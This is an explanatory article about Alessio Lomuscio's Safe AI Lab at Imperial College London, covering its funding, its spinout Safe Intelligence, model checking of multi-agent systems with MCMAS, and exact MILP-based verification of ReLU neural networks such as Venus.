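# Alessio Lomuscio's Safe AI Lab at Imperial College London and its verification of neural networks and multi-agent systems

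## The lab, its funding and its case for formal verification

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) at Imperial College London develops methods and software for making AI systems safe to deploy. Alessio Lomuscio, Imperial's Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence, leads it. The group looks for weaknesses in AI systems, proves properties of their behaviour, trains them to be more robust and monitors them after deployment. The systems range from the perception of autonomous machines to conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows. The group was still called the Verification of Autonomous Systems Lab in a 2021 conference notice, Tommy Flowers Network's *Data Science*. The older name reflects the group's distinguishing focus on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case covered, or finding a case where it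 does not.

### Testing and proving

People usually test an AI model by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. This establishes how the model behaves on those inputs only. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, gives the example of an AI autopilot that has to land an aircraft at sunset. A test tries the lighting of one specific sunset, while verification aims to cover all the changes of light that a sunset could create.

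Running more tests does not close the gap. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels. If each pixel can keep its shade or become one shade lighter or darker, the image has 3^784 possible versions, or about 10^374. Nobody can run a model on all of them, but a proof can treat them as a single set.

A verifier (the program that does the checking) needs a *specification* to prove anything. This is the requirement written in precise mathematical or logical form. If the system violates the specification, the verifier should produce a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run of the system that shows the violation.

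In much of the lab's recent work, the system being verified is a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In many networks that function is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows.

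*Local robustness*, a specification that recurs throughout this work, requires a network's decision to stay the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. For a picture x₀ and a distance ε, every picture whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε must get the same label as x₀.

A toy network with one input and three ReLU nodes is enough to see how this differs from testing:

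y = 10·max(x − 0.4, 0) − 20·max(x − 0.5, 0) + 10·max(x − 0.6, 0)

Suppose the specification is that y stays at or below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Tests at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 all give y = 0, so all four pass. But the output spikes between 0.4 and 0.6 and reaches 1 at x = 0.5, which makes 0.5 a counterexample. A verifier can find it without relying on a lucky test, because the formula is a straight line between each point and the next in the list 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. A straight line has its largest value at one of its ends, so calculating y at those five points is enough to check the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs.

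The looser specification y ≤ 2 is true. A faster verifier might bound each ReLU term separately. Over this range, the three terms lie between 0 and 0.6, 0 and 0.5, and 0 and 0.4, so y cannot exceed 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 10. That bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2, so the faster verifier has to return "unknown". Such a verifier is *sound*, because it never declares a specification satisfied when it is violated, but it is not *complete*. A complete verifier always settles whether the specification holds, given enough time and memory. The slower method, which works stretch by stretch, is both sound and complete.

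### From the logic of knowledge to neural networks

Lomuscio came to these problems from logic. After an engineering degree in Milan, he took a doctorate at Birmingham in 1999 with a thesis on how idealised agents share knowledge. The thesis was in epistemic logic, a logic for stating what each agent knows, and studied multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots each act on their own information. He then taught at King's College London and University College London before moving to Imperial in 2006.

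*Can autonomous machines be trusted?*, Imperial College London's notice for Lomuscio's inaugural lecture, dates his shift from pure logic to verification to 2002. It lists autonomous underwater vehicles, web services and security protocols among the applications. The main method was model checking, which automatically checks a logical specification against all reachable states of a model of a system. Lomuscio built the model checker MCMAS with Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi.

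The obstacle was the number of possible states a system can have. According to an Imperial licensing sheet hosted by the EU-Japan Centre, a washing machine has about 10² and an autonomous system up to 10⁹⁰, while model checking could handle around 10²⁰. Much of the group's work between 2010 and 2017 aimed to close this gap for robot swarms and other systems.

Machine learning posed a different problem because the earlier methods were suited to systems that people had programmed. Lomuscio's timeline of research themes shows work on verifying machine learning models starting between 2015 and 2020, followed by work on larger networks and richer perception models up to 2024. Since 2025 the themes have been multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, AI agents, and "physical AI" such as robots.

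Lomuscio built the lab's two open-source neural network verifiers with several others, including Panagiotis Kouvaros, who worked on Venus, and Patrick Henriksen, who worked on VeriNet. Kouvaros and Henriksen also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Benedikt Brückner on computing tighter bounds. It is one of several papers by the group listed in the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Publications*. In others, Brückner and Lomuscio verify networks against convolutional perturbations, which include blurring, and Atri Vivek Sharma and Kouvaros train robust ensembles of decision trees. In a 2026 paper, M. Stoica and Abdelrahman Hekal study how to detect inputs unlike those a model learned from. Another lab member, *Sherwin Varghese*, studies how to scale verification to systems that process video.

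The Safe AI Lab is easy to confuse with Francesco Belardinelli's Formal Methods in AI lab, a separate group at Imperial with a similar purpose. The members of Belardinelli's group listed in Imperial College London's *Current members* mostly work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Francis Rhys Ward, a graduate of that group, wrote a doctorate on deception in AI agents.

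### Funding and the doctoral centre

Public money has paid for most of the research. Lomuscio held a Leadership Fellowship from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). AcademicJobs, a careers site and not a strong authority, dates the fellowship to 2010. The EPSRC and the Royal Academy of Engineering also funded the work on swarms from 2012 to 2020.

Lomuscio's largest personal award came in 2018, when the Academy gave him one of ten Chairs in Emerging Technologies. Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies* gives its value as £1.3 million over ten years. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018) describes a five-year term, renewable for five more. Lomuscio still used the title in late 2026, so it was evidently renewed.

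The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Projects* lists three further projects, all now finished. Assured Autonomy (2018–2022) was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Secure AI Assistants (2020–2024) was funded by EPSRC and also involved King's College London, according to King's *Faculty and Research Staff*. EVENFLOW (2022–2025), funded by the European Union through Horizon Europe, dealt with forecasting complex events.

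The lab also draws doctoral students from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London and Imperial run together. The EPSRC, which is part of UKRI, awarded the centre £6,865,984 for 2019 to 2027, according to the centre director's King's page, *Research interests*. The centre has a target of around 60 PhD students, according to a former co-director's King's page, *Administrative Experience*.

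The centre specialises in model-based AI, meaning systems that reason from an explicit representation of their problem, such as logical rules or a plan. In the centre's name, "safe" means that there are guarantees about a system's behaviour, and "trusted" means that an ordinary user can have well-placed confidence in the system's decisions and its reasons for them.

Lomuscio is almost certainly no longer Deputy Director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. The centre's *People* page lists him among previous members of the leadership, as founding Deputy Director, and by November 2026 Belardinelli's lab was giving the deputy's title to Belardinelli. King's College London's profile, *Professor Alessio Lomuscio*, still describes him as Deputy Director.

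### Safe Intelligence

In 2021 Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence to sell verification to businesses, and he is its Chief Technology Officer. The Chief Executive is Steven Willmott, who first led the company's product and engineering and had earlier founded the software infrastructure firm 3scale. Some of the research staff have also written papers with the lab, including Kouvaros, Sharma and Brückner, who all appear on the company's team page, *Making AI safe and secure*.

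The company raised £4.15 million in seed funding in February 2025, as UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* reported. Amadeus Capital Partners led the round, joined by OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures.

The original product is a platform with command-line tools for neural networks and decision trees that process images or tabular data. It searches for fragile spots in a model and retrains the model to remove them, a step the company calls "robustification". *Safe Intelligence raises £4M to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI*, in Startups Magazine, gives an example from lending, where an unexpected combination of details in an application could swing a risk model's result. The platform checks whether decisions remain stable under such variation. Customers can build their own libraries of disturbances for these checks. Besides finance, the company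 has targeted aviation, robotics and mobility, and Silverman mentions AI for autonomous cargo aircraft.

In 2026 it added a second product, Spec27, for AI agents and applications. A customer writes what the agent should do, and Spec27 uses that description to generate tests of the agent's robustness and security. According to AI Engineer's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026), a conference profile of the company, Spec27 works through the same access points as an ordinary user and needs no access to the model or code.

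### Lomuscio's argument

The lab's case for formal verification has changed little since 2018. It starts with the argument that AI systems are taking over tasks in which mistakes do more harm, from driving to banking and healthcare, so it matters more than it used to whether they work.

The next premise is that learned models are fragile in a way that ordinary software is not. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and engineers have no readable program in which to spot the fault beforehand. At the time of the seed round, Lomuscio compared AI with older technology: "Today we have reliable hardware and very dependable software." On this view, AI should reach the same standard.

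In the abstract of a February 2025 talk, Imperial College London's *I-X Research Presentations*, Lomuscio argues that testing is not enough because its coverage is inherently limited and it is expensive in several domains. Verification can establish whether a model is robust to infinitely many changes of lighting around an input, or to particular patterns of noise. It can also handle changes that are hard to describe pixel by pixel, such as a new background or an object rotated in three dimensions. For these, the specification refers to a *latent space*, a compressed internal description of images in which such changes correspond to moving along certain directions.

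The last premise is that developers can combine verification with training to get models that are more robust from the start. IEEE AESS's *Towards the assurance of AI-based systems via formal verification*, the abstract of a similar talk, concludes that combining the two can enable deployment in industry, and cites work with Boeing on detecting runways. Imperial's 2018 announcement went further, calling for a regulatory policy that would use verification to certify autonomous and AI systems.

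The guarantee described in the talks covers only the neighbourhoods of selected inputs. Somebody still selects those inputs, much as a tester would, and the space between the neighbourhoods remains unchecked. For a vision model, each chosen picture now stands for an infinite set of similar pictures, which is a large gain over testing but still well short of covering every picture the camera could take. The licensing sheet for the earlier agent tools offered predictions "in all possible circumstances". That is reasonable shorthand for a model checker that covers every state of a model, but not for a local robustness proof.

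### Objections

A proof is only as useful as its specification, and a network can be locally robust without being accurate. A network that outputs "runway" for every picture is robust because its answer never changes. If a network misclassifies a picture of a taxiway as a runway, a robustness proof around that picture guarantees the same error for all the pictures nearby. Local robustness is useful only if the model is already accurate, which people check by testing.

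In his talks, Lomuscio partly addresses this by widening what a specification can express. The problem is harder for AI agents. *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet* (Willmott, 2026) uses the example of a customer-service agent that must never give a discount above ten per cent. The rule is easy to state, but Willmott concedes that testing for sure that an agent never violates it is "pretty hard". Even deciding which rewordings of a request should get the same answer takes knowledge of the business, since a general language model may treat "gross profit" and "gross sales" as interchangeable.

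Another objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world. To verify a runway detector against fog, researchers have to express fog as a formula, perhaps one that blends every pixel towards grey. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and scatters the runway lights. The proof doesn't establish that the formula resembles real fog, so researchers have to check that by measurement.

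*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, agrees that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions and a match between the formal object and the deployed system, but does not consider this a defect. It argues that these boundaries give the evidence its meaning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar list as a standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The standard covers whether the proofs are sound, whether the tool is fit for the job and whether the verified model corresponds to the real system.

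This seems the right way to read the objection, at least as applied to Lomuscio. The objection is much stronger against proposals to prove physical outcomes, such as that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful. The lab's claims about neural networks are mostly about the outputs of the network, which is already a mathematical object.

The objection from size is harder to answer. The toy network above had three ReLU nodes and four stretches to check. In general, each node is either on or off, so n nodes allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a method that had to check them all would fail even on fairly small networks. When Imperial announced the 2018 chair, it warned that many current and future systems would be "entirely impossible to verify". Lomuscio planned at the time to begin with simple feed-forward and convolutional networks and work up to large and recurrent ones, whose outputs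 feed back into later steps.

In 2025 Safe Intelligence reported validating image classifiers with up to 300 million adjustable parameters by a method called H²V, whose soundness depends on specified conditions. Language models are harder to verify, Willmott explains in *Spec27*, because the models and the range of possible inputs are massive, and the people who want assurance often have no access to the underlying model. At the time of its 2025 funding round, the company expected to apply some of its verification techniques to language models later. The product it released for them in 2026 generates test cases.

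## Model checking systems of interacting agents

The lab's first verification tools were for programmed systems, where an engineer can write down the rules each agent follows. A model of such a system usually has finitely many states, so a model checker can in principle cover them all.

### Interpreted systems and knowledge

The group describes these systems as *interpreted systems*, a formalism that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in their 1995 book *Reasoning about Knowledge*. A standard small example is the bit transmission problem, in which a sender tries to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages but not alter them. The sender repeats the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver sends nothing until it gets the bit, then sends acknowledgements forever.

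An interpreted system gives each agent four components:

- *Local states* hold all the information the agent has. The sender has four, because the bit is 0 or 1 and an acknowledgement has or has not arrived. The receiver has three: still waiting, received 0 and received 1.
- *Actions* are the things the agent can do. The sender can send 0, send 1 or do nothing.
- A *protocol* lists the actions open to the agent in each local state. Once the sender has its acknowledgement, it can only do nothing.
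- An *update rule* gives the agent's next local state, based on its current one and the actions of all the agents in that round.

The channel is modelled as another agent, called the environment. In each round it delivers messages in both directions, in one direction or not at all, and neither of the other agents controls which.

A *global state* lists every agent's local state at one moment. Excluding the channel, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of sender and receiver states, but the system can reach only six. For instance, the sender can never have an acknowledgement while the receiver is still waiting.

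Let lᵢ(g) be agent i's local state in global state g. Agent i *knows* φ in g, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every reachable global state g′ with lᵢ(g′) = lᵢ(g), that is, in every reachable state the agent cannot tell apart from g. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, calls this a "bird's eye" notion of knowledge. The agent's local state contains enough information to establish φ, even if the agent never does the reasoning.

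Suppose the bit is 0. The receiver's and sender's knowledge then develops as follows:

| Stage | Receiver knows the bit | Sender knows that the receiver knows it | Receiver knows that the sender knows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message has arrived | No | No | No |
| The bit has arrived | Yes | No | No |
| An acknowledgement has arrived | Yes | Yes | No |

The sender's local state does not change when the bit arrives, so the sender cannot tell that the message got through until it receives the acknowledgement. But the receiver's local state is the same before and after its acknowledgement gets through, so the last column never turns to "yes". If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, the sender would not know whether that second acknowledgement had arrived.

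Specifications combine knowledge with time. The operator AG means "in every state of every possible run", so the central requirement on the protocol is

AG((acknowledged ∧ bit = 0) → K_S K_R (bit = 0)),

where S is the sender and R the receiver. This is true. It becomes false if it demands *common knowledge*, which means that both agents know the bit is 0, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

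### When an agent malfunctions

In the basic problem only the channel is unreliable, but Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* also allows agents to break their own protocols. It divides each agent's local states into correct ("green") and faulty ("red") ones. One new operator, Oᵢφ, means that φ holds in every state where agent i is green. Another expresses what agent i knows on the assumption that agent j is working correctly. It requires φ to hold in every state that i cannot tell apart from the actual one and in which j is green.

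In *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005) tested two faulty versions of the bit transmission problem, checking whether a sender that has an acknowledgement always knows that the receiver knows the bit. This property held when the receiver sometimes failed to acknowledge, because any acknowledgement that arrived was genuine. The property failed when the receiver could acknowledge a bit it had never received, because the sender could not tell a false acknowledgement from a real one.

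If the sender assumes that the receiver is working correctly, the states with false acknowledgements are excluded and the requirement holds again. Each check took about 0.05 seconds.

However, knowledge under an assumption can be wrong. Ordinary knowledge implies truth because the actual state is always among those the agent must consider. If the receiver is faulty, the assumption excludes the actual state. The operator still helps engineers see which component a guarantee depends on. Lomuscio and Sergot also add a controller that blocks false acknowledgements, so the sender can rely on the controller instead of the receiver.

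### How MCMAS reaches a verdict

MCMAS, the lab's model checker, automates this reasoning. The user writes a program in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language) that defines each agent's variables, actions, protocol and update rule, and lists the initial states and the formulas to check. *Fairness conditions* can exclude unrealistic runs. In the bit transmission program in Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi's *MCMAS* (2015), one such condition requires the channel to work in both directions infinitely often, so it cannot block messages forever.

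MCMAS then encodes states as strings of bits, and sets of states as logical formulas over those bits. Three bits would be enough for the six states in the example: b for the value being sent, r for whether the receiver has it, and a for whether the sender has an acknowledgement. The formula "r or not a" describes all six states, since it excludes only those where the sender has an acknowledgement but the receiver doesn't have the value.

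The tool stores each formula as an ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a decision tree that tests one variable at a time, with identical branches merged and tests that don't affect the result removed. For example, the diagram for "r or not a" doesn't test b. In an example from Lomuscio and colleagues, a tree of 15 nodes shrinks to a diagram of five.

MCMAS finds the reachable states by starting with the initial states, adding every state that can follow in one round, and repeating this until no new states appear. The resulting set is called a *fixed point* because repeating the step doesn't change it.

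MCMAS evaluates formulas from the inside out. For K_R (bit = 0), it collects the three states in which the bit is 1 and adds any state the receiver cannot tell apart from one of them. This adds the state where the bit is 0 and the receiver is still waiting. The receiver knows that the bit is 0 in the two remaining states. Applying the same procedure for the sender leaves only the state with an acknowledgement, as in the table.

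Computing common knowledge requires another fixed point. MCMAS again starts from the states in which the bit is 1, but this time it keeps adding states that *either* agent cannot tell apart from one already in the set. The receiver's uncertainty adds the waiting state, the sender's uncertainty adds the state where the bit has arrived, and the receiver's uncertainty then adds the acknowledged state. No states remain outside the set, so the bit's value is never common knowledge.

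Finally, MCMAS checks whether every initial state is in the set where the whole formula is true. If the formula fails, the tool can usually show a counterexample. For a failed knowledge claim, the counterexample includes a state that the agent cannot rule out and in which the supposed fact is false. When it is true that a certain kind of run exists, MCMAS can produce one as a *witness*.

A common benchmark is the dining cryptographers protocol. Some cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out which without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours secretly tosses a coin, and each cryptographer announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. Two cryptographers see each coin, so if everyone tells the truth, the number of "different" announcements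 is even. An odd number means that a cryptographer paid, but the others cannot tell who.

With 60 cryptographers there are 2⁶⁰ coin results and 61 possible payers, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ starting situations. MCMAS verified the privacy requirement in 14 seconds. Two other checkers for knowledge, MCK and MCTK, failed to finish within 24 hours at that size, and MCK also failed with 30 cryptographers. The protocol is an unusually favourable case because its regular structure compresses well. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, put the usual limit at around 10¹² reachable states.

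The size of a BDD also depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. In the 2005 experiments, the run with seven cryptographers took 11 minutes and the run with eight took 2 hours 40 minutes, because the software could not find an order that kept the BDD small in reasonable time.

### Searching short runs

A different method, *bounded model checking*, looks for a run of limited length that shows some behaviour is possible. Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced it in 1999 for specifications about time alone, and Penczek and Lomuscio extended it to specifications about knowledge. The method translates "there is such a run of at most k steps" into a formula whose variables are each true or false, and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the method increases k and tries again.

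This works well for finding faults. Woźna, Lomuscio and Penczek applied it to the faulty versions of the bit transmission problem. If the receiver can send false acknowledgements, the sender's guarantee can fail in a single round. The receiver sends an acknowledgement before it has received the bit, and the channel delivers the acknowledgement but loses the bit.

Proving that there is no fault is much harder. Failing to find a bad run of ten steps does not rule out one of eleven, and in general the search can prove that there is no fault only when the run length k reaches the size of the model. MCMAS covers all reachable states from the start, but its diagrams may not fit in memory. VerICS, a SAT-based checker from the Polish Academy of Sciences, handles models of between 10⁶ and 10⁵⁰ states, with k between about 10 and 40. It does not necessarily explore all of these states, since a short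 run may visit only a tiny part of the model.

### What a group can bring about

Some requirements concern what agents can achieve. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses them with formulas such as ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ, which means that the group Γ has a strategy that makes φ true at some point, whatever the other agents do.

Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with an old Chinese story about a general, Tian Ji, who races three horses against a king's. The king's fast, medium and slow horses each beat the general's horse of the same class, and the king always runs them from fastest to slowest. MCMAS confirms that the general can win and gives a witness in which he races his slow horse against the king's fast one and loses, then beats the king's medium horse with his fast one and the king's slow horse with his medium one.

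When an agent lacks information, a winning strategy may exist that the agent doesn't know enough to follow. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and an agent has to name the side facing up. One of the two answers must be right, but an agent that cannot see the coin cannot be sure of choosing it. MCMAS therefore has an option that restricts agents to *uniform* strategies, in which an agent must act the same way whenever its local state is the same.

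These strategies depend only on the current local state, so there are finitely many of them. Under *perfect recall*, an agent can base its choice on everything it has observed so far, and histories can grow without limit. The checking problem is then undecidable for groups with imperfect information, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

The reason is that such a game can imitate any computer program. In one version, an opponent separately questions two teammates about successive steps of a program's run. Neither hears the other's questions, and the team loses if their answers are inconsistent. Their only safe strategy is for both to recite the program's true run. If they also lose when the program halts, they have a strategy that never loses exactly when the program runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

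A later extension, *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), checks specifications written in strategy logic, whose formulas can refer directly to strategies. The logic can express a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The size of the BDDs was the main limit on the tool's performance.

### Swarms of any size

All these methods check a fixed number of agents. A designer of robot swarms may want a guarantee that holds for ten robots and for ten thousand. *Parameterised verification* can sometimes provide one by finding a *cutoff*, a number c such that if a property holds for every system of up to c agents, it holds for any number of agents.

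Another standard example shows how this is possible. Several trains share a tunnel with room for only one. A train may enter only when a light is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The requirement is that whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not. Train 1 can always tell whether it is in the tunnel, so the requirement holds exactly when no reachable state has both trains inside.

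Here the cutoff is two. Suppose a system of 100 trains had a run that put trains 1 and 2 in the tunnel together. Whenever one of the other 98 trains entered the tunnel, the light stayed red until that train left, and neither train 1 nor train 2 could enter in the meantime. Removing every move made by those 98 trains therefore leaves a possible run of the two-train system, with the same collision. So if two trains are safe, any larger number is too.

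The argument works only if the trains follow identical rules and affect one another only through the light, and if a completed visit leaves the light as it was before. A property about three trains would need a new argument, and so would a controller that counted the trains passing through.

In 2013 Kouvaros and Lomuscio published cutoff techniques for whole classes of interpreted systems. MCMAS-P, an experimental version of the model checker, handles unbounded numbers of agents. In its licensing sheet, Imperial College London advertises guarantees for "millions of agents" from the analysis of two or three. Such guarantees are possible where a suitable cutoff exists, but parameterised verification is undecidable in general, so no tool can find a cutoff for every system.

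The lab later extended this work to agents whose behaviour is partly random. A specification can require, for example, that a swarm reaches agreement within 20 rounds with probability at least 0.95. Imperial College London's *Software* lists four verifiers of this kind, all built on the probabilistic model checker PRISM. The first, from 2018, checks whether a property with a time limit emerges in a swarm. The second, from 2019, uses *counter abstraction*, which records how many agents are in each local state but not which ones. Two more followed in 2020, one for strategic properties and one for swarms whose members may be faulty. Another tool, MCMAS-OP, handles systems that agents can join or leave at runtime.

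### Applications

Security protocols suit this approach because their requirements are often about who knows what. Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio built a compiler that translates protocols from public collections into ISPL and their goals into formulas about knowledge. Lomuscio and colleagues report using MCMAS to confirm known bugs in some key-establishment protocols and verify that others were correct. When a protocol failed, an analyst could identify the attack from the counterexample.

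In its work on web services, the group studied a contract under which several companies supply and install software and hardware for a client. The model had about a million reachable states. MCMAS showed in a few seconds that a client who has not broken the contract always knows that either the system is correctly installed or some third party will face a penalty.

In 2011 Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues applied the methods to an autonomous underwater vehicle. They examined its fault tolerance (whether it can carry on when something breaks) and its ability to diagnose its own faults. Diagnosis is again a question about knowledge, since the vehicle must be able to tell a state with a fault from one without. The lab offers a compiler for such studies that automatically inserts faults into an ISPL program, for example by making a network node stop sending.

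Artifact-centric systems organise a business process around records such as orders, each with its own data and stages. The data can take infinitely many values, so the state space may be infinite. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi showed that checking such systems is undecidable in general, but that for a class of systems that hold a limited amount of data at any time, a finite model can be checked instead of the infinite one. The lab's GSMC tool checks artifact-centric systems written in the Guard-Stage-Milestone language. It uses predicate abstraction, which groups states by which of a few chosen statements are true in them.

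### Limits of the method

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program, and no encoding removes this problem for all systems. When Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on a card game, it took 8 seconds with ten cards, 9 minutes with twelve and almost 5 hours with fourteen. It did not finish within a day with sixteen.

Exploiting a system's structure can help a great deal, but not always. One technique, *partial-order reduction*, skips runs that differ only in the order of independent actions. Lomuscio and Penczek report that it cut the model of ten trains from more than 2,000 states to 39. With the same logic, it made almost no difference to the model of the dining cryptographers.

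The other limit is the model, which a person usually writes. Lomuscio and colleagues call encoding several web services by hand "error-prone", so they built a compiler to do it. A small mistake can change the system being checked. For example, if a number in an ISPL program goes above its declared maximum, MCMAS replaces it with a permitted value and continues, unless the user has turned on a check for this.

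A model without such slips can still leave out something important. The bit transmission proof assumes that the channel never alters a message. If a real channel can turn a 0 into a 1, an acknowledgement no longer shows that the receiver has the right bit, although the proof about the model remains correct. The method also needs decision rules that somebody can write down, so agents controlled by neural networks required different tools.

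## Exact verification of ReLU networks

A ReLU network consists only of weighted sums and the function max(x, 0), and linear constraints can describe both exactly using one yes-or-no variable per node. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used this to turn verification into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They solved these programs with Gurobi, an existing commercial solver.

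### From a network to a linear program

Let z be a node's weighted input, including its constant, and x its output. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M. Each node then has four constraints:

- x ≥ z
- x ≤ z + Mδ
- x ≥ 0
- x ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first two constraints force x = z, and the third means z cannot be negative. If δ = 1, the last two force x = 0, and the first means z cannot be positive. Either way, x = max(z, 0). For z = 3, the only solution is δ = 0 and x = 3, while for z = −2 it is δ = 1 and x = 0.

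M has to be larger than any value that can occur at the node. If M = 1 and z = 3, for example, neither value of δ gives a solution. The program would then exclude actual behaviour of the network, and the verifier could report a faulty network as safe.

The full program combines these constraints for every ReLU node with linear constraints that describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Lomuscio and Maganti show that it has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces a forbidden output. If there is such an input, running the network on it gives a value for every z and x, and choosing each δ to match completes a solution. Conversely, the constraints force every node to output max(z, 0), so any solution describes a real run of the network. In exact arithmetic, the method is therefore sound and complete, since any solution gives a counterexample and the lack of a solution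 proves that none exists.

Lomuscio and Maganti tested their method on a standard control problem, in which a controller must keep a pole upright that is hinged to a cart on a short track. At each step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Their network had four inputs (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole), three hidden layers of 16 nodes, and two outputs that score the two pushes.

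The first two specifications required pushing right to score at least 100 more than pushing left when the pole leans right. One covered a single state, so running the network once would have been enough to check it. The other covered every state in which the pole leans by 4 to 5 degrees and the other three inputs are close to zero. The last two specifications required pushing right to score at least 10 more than pushing left near the left end of the track.

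Gurobi found no solution for the first three, which proved them. The fourth, which allowed a wider range of speeds and angles, failed. In under a second, Gurobi found a state in which the cart is near the left end and still moving left, the pole is almost upright, and the controller pushes the wrong way.

Each of the four specifications concerns a single decision. The group's later tool, NSVerify, uses the same encoding and can also check an agent's behaviour over several steps.

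### Rounding errors

The proof of correctness assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If rounding makes a real counterexample violate a constraint by a tiny amount, the solver may report that there is no solution, and the verifier will then report a false property as proved.

Lomuscio and Maganti therefore give each node a small allowance ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the first two constraints to x ≥ z − ε and x ≤ z + Mδ + ε. Gurobi minimizes the sum of these allowances, which may not exceed 10⁻⁶ (or 10⁻⁴ when the network's inputs must be 0 or 1). A run that narrowly misses a constraint still counts as a solution. This can produce false counterexamples, but running the network on the input will expose them.

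The allowance makes false proofs less likely but does not rule them out. The limit of 10⁻⁶, about ten times the rounding unit of 32-bit numbers, is sensible, but Lomuscio and Maganti did not calculate how much error can build up across a network's layers and inside the solver.

A stricter approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. Some verifiers now offer guarantees that account for rounding, including PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List. Its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). According to the 2026 description, this applies to calculations on a CPU. Many of the fastest verifiers rely on graphics processors (GPUs).

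Rounding also causes trouble when tools disagree. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same problems, used to accept counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tool could then prove a specification while another refuted it with an input just outside the allowed range, and both could count as correct.

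Since 2026 the input has had to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. The verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers fix the software version, which makes the verdict repeatable, but another version might give a different output.

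### Venus and dependencies between nodes

Many nodes do not need a δ. If a node's weighted input z lies between 1 and 4 for every allowed input, the node is always active and x = z. If z is always negative, the node is always inactive and x = 0. Only *unstable* nodes, where z can be positive or negative, need a δ. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced Venus, a verifier that reduces the number of combinations of active and inactive states a solver has to consider.

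MILP solvers search the combinations by branch and bound. The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a relaxed problem that it can solve quickly. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the specification holds. If the solver finds a solution in which every δ is 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional δ, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats this in each branch. It discards any branch whose relaxed problem has no solution.

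Venus uses each node's own lower and upper bounds in place of M. Tight bounds let it discard branches earlier. For a node with z between −1 and 2, the relaxed problem allows an output of up to 2/3 when z = 0, although the true output is 0. If the only known bounds were −100 and 100, it would allow up to 50.

Venus also searches for cases where the state of one node determines the state of another. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, node A has an output in [0, 2], node B has an output in [0, 1], and node C in the next layer receives A − B. B is unstable, and so is C, because its input lies in [−1, 2]. If B is inactive, its output is 0 and C receives a value in [0, 2], so C must be active.

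This rules out one of the four joint states of B and C, the one where both are inactive. In Venus, δ = 1 means a node is active (the reverse of the 2017 encoding), so the extra constraint is δ_B + δ_C ≥ 1. It removes a quarter of the combinations of node states in the network.

Nodes in the same layer can depend on each other too. If one node receives x − 1 and another x + 1, the second must be active whenever the first is.

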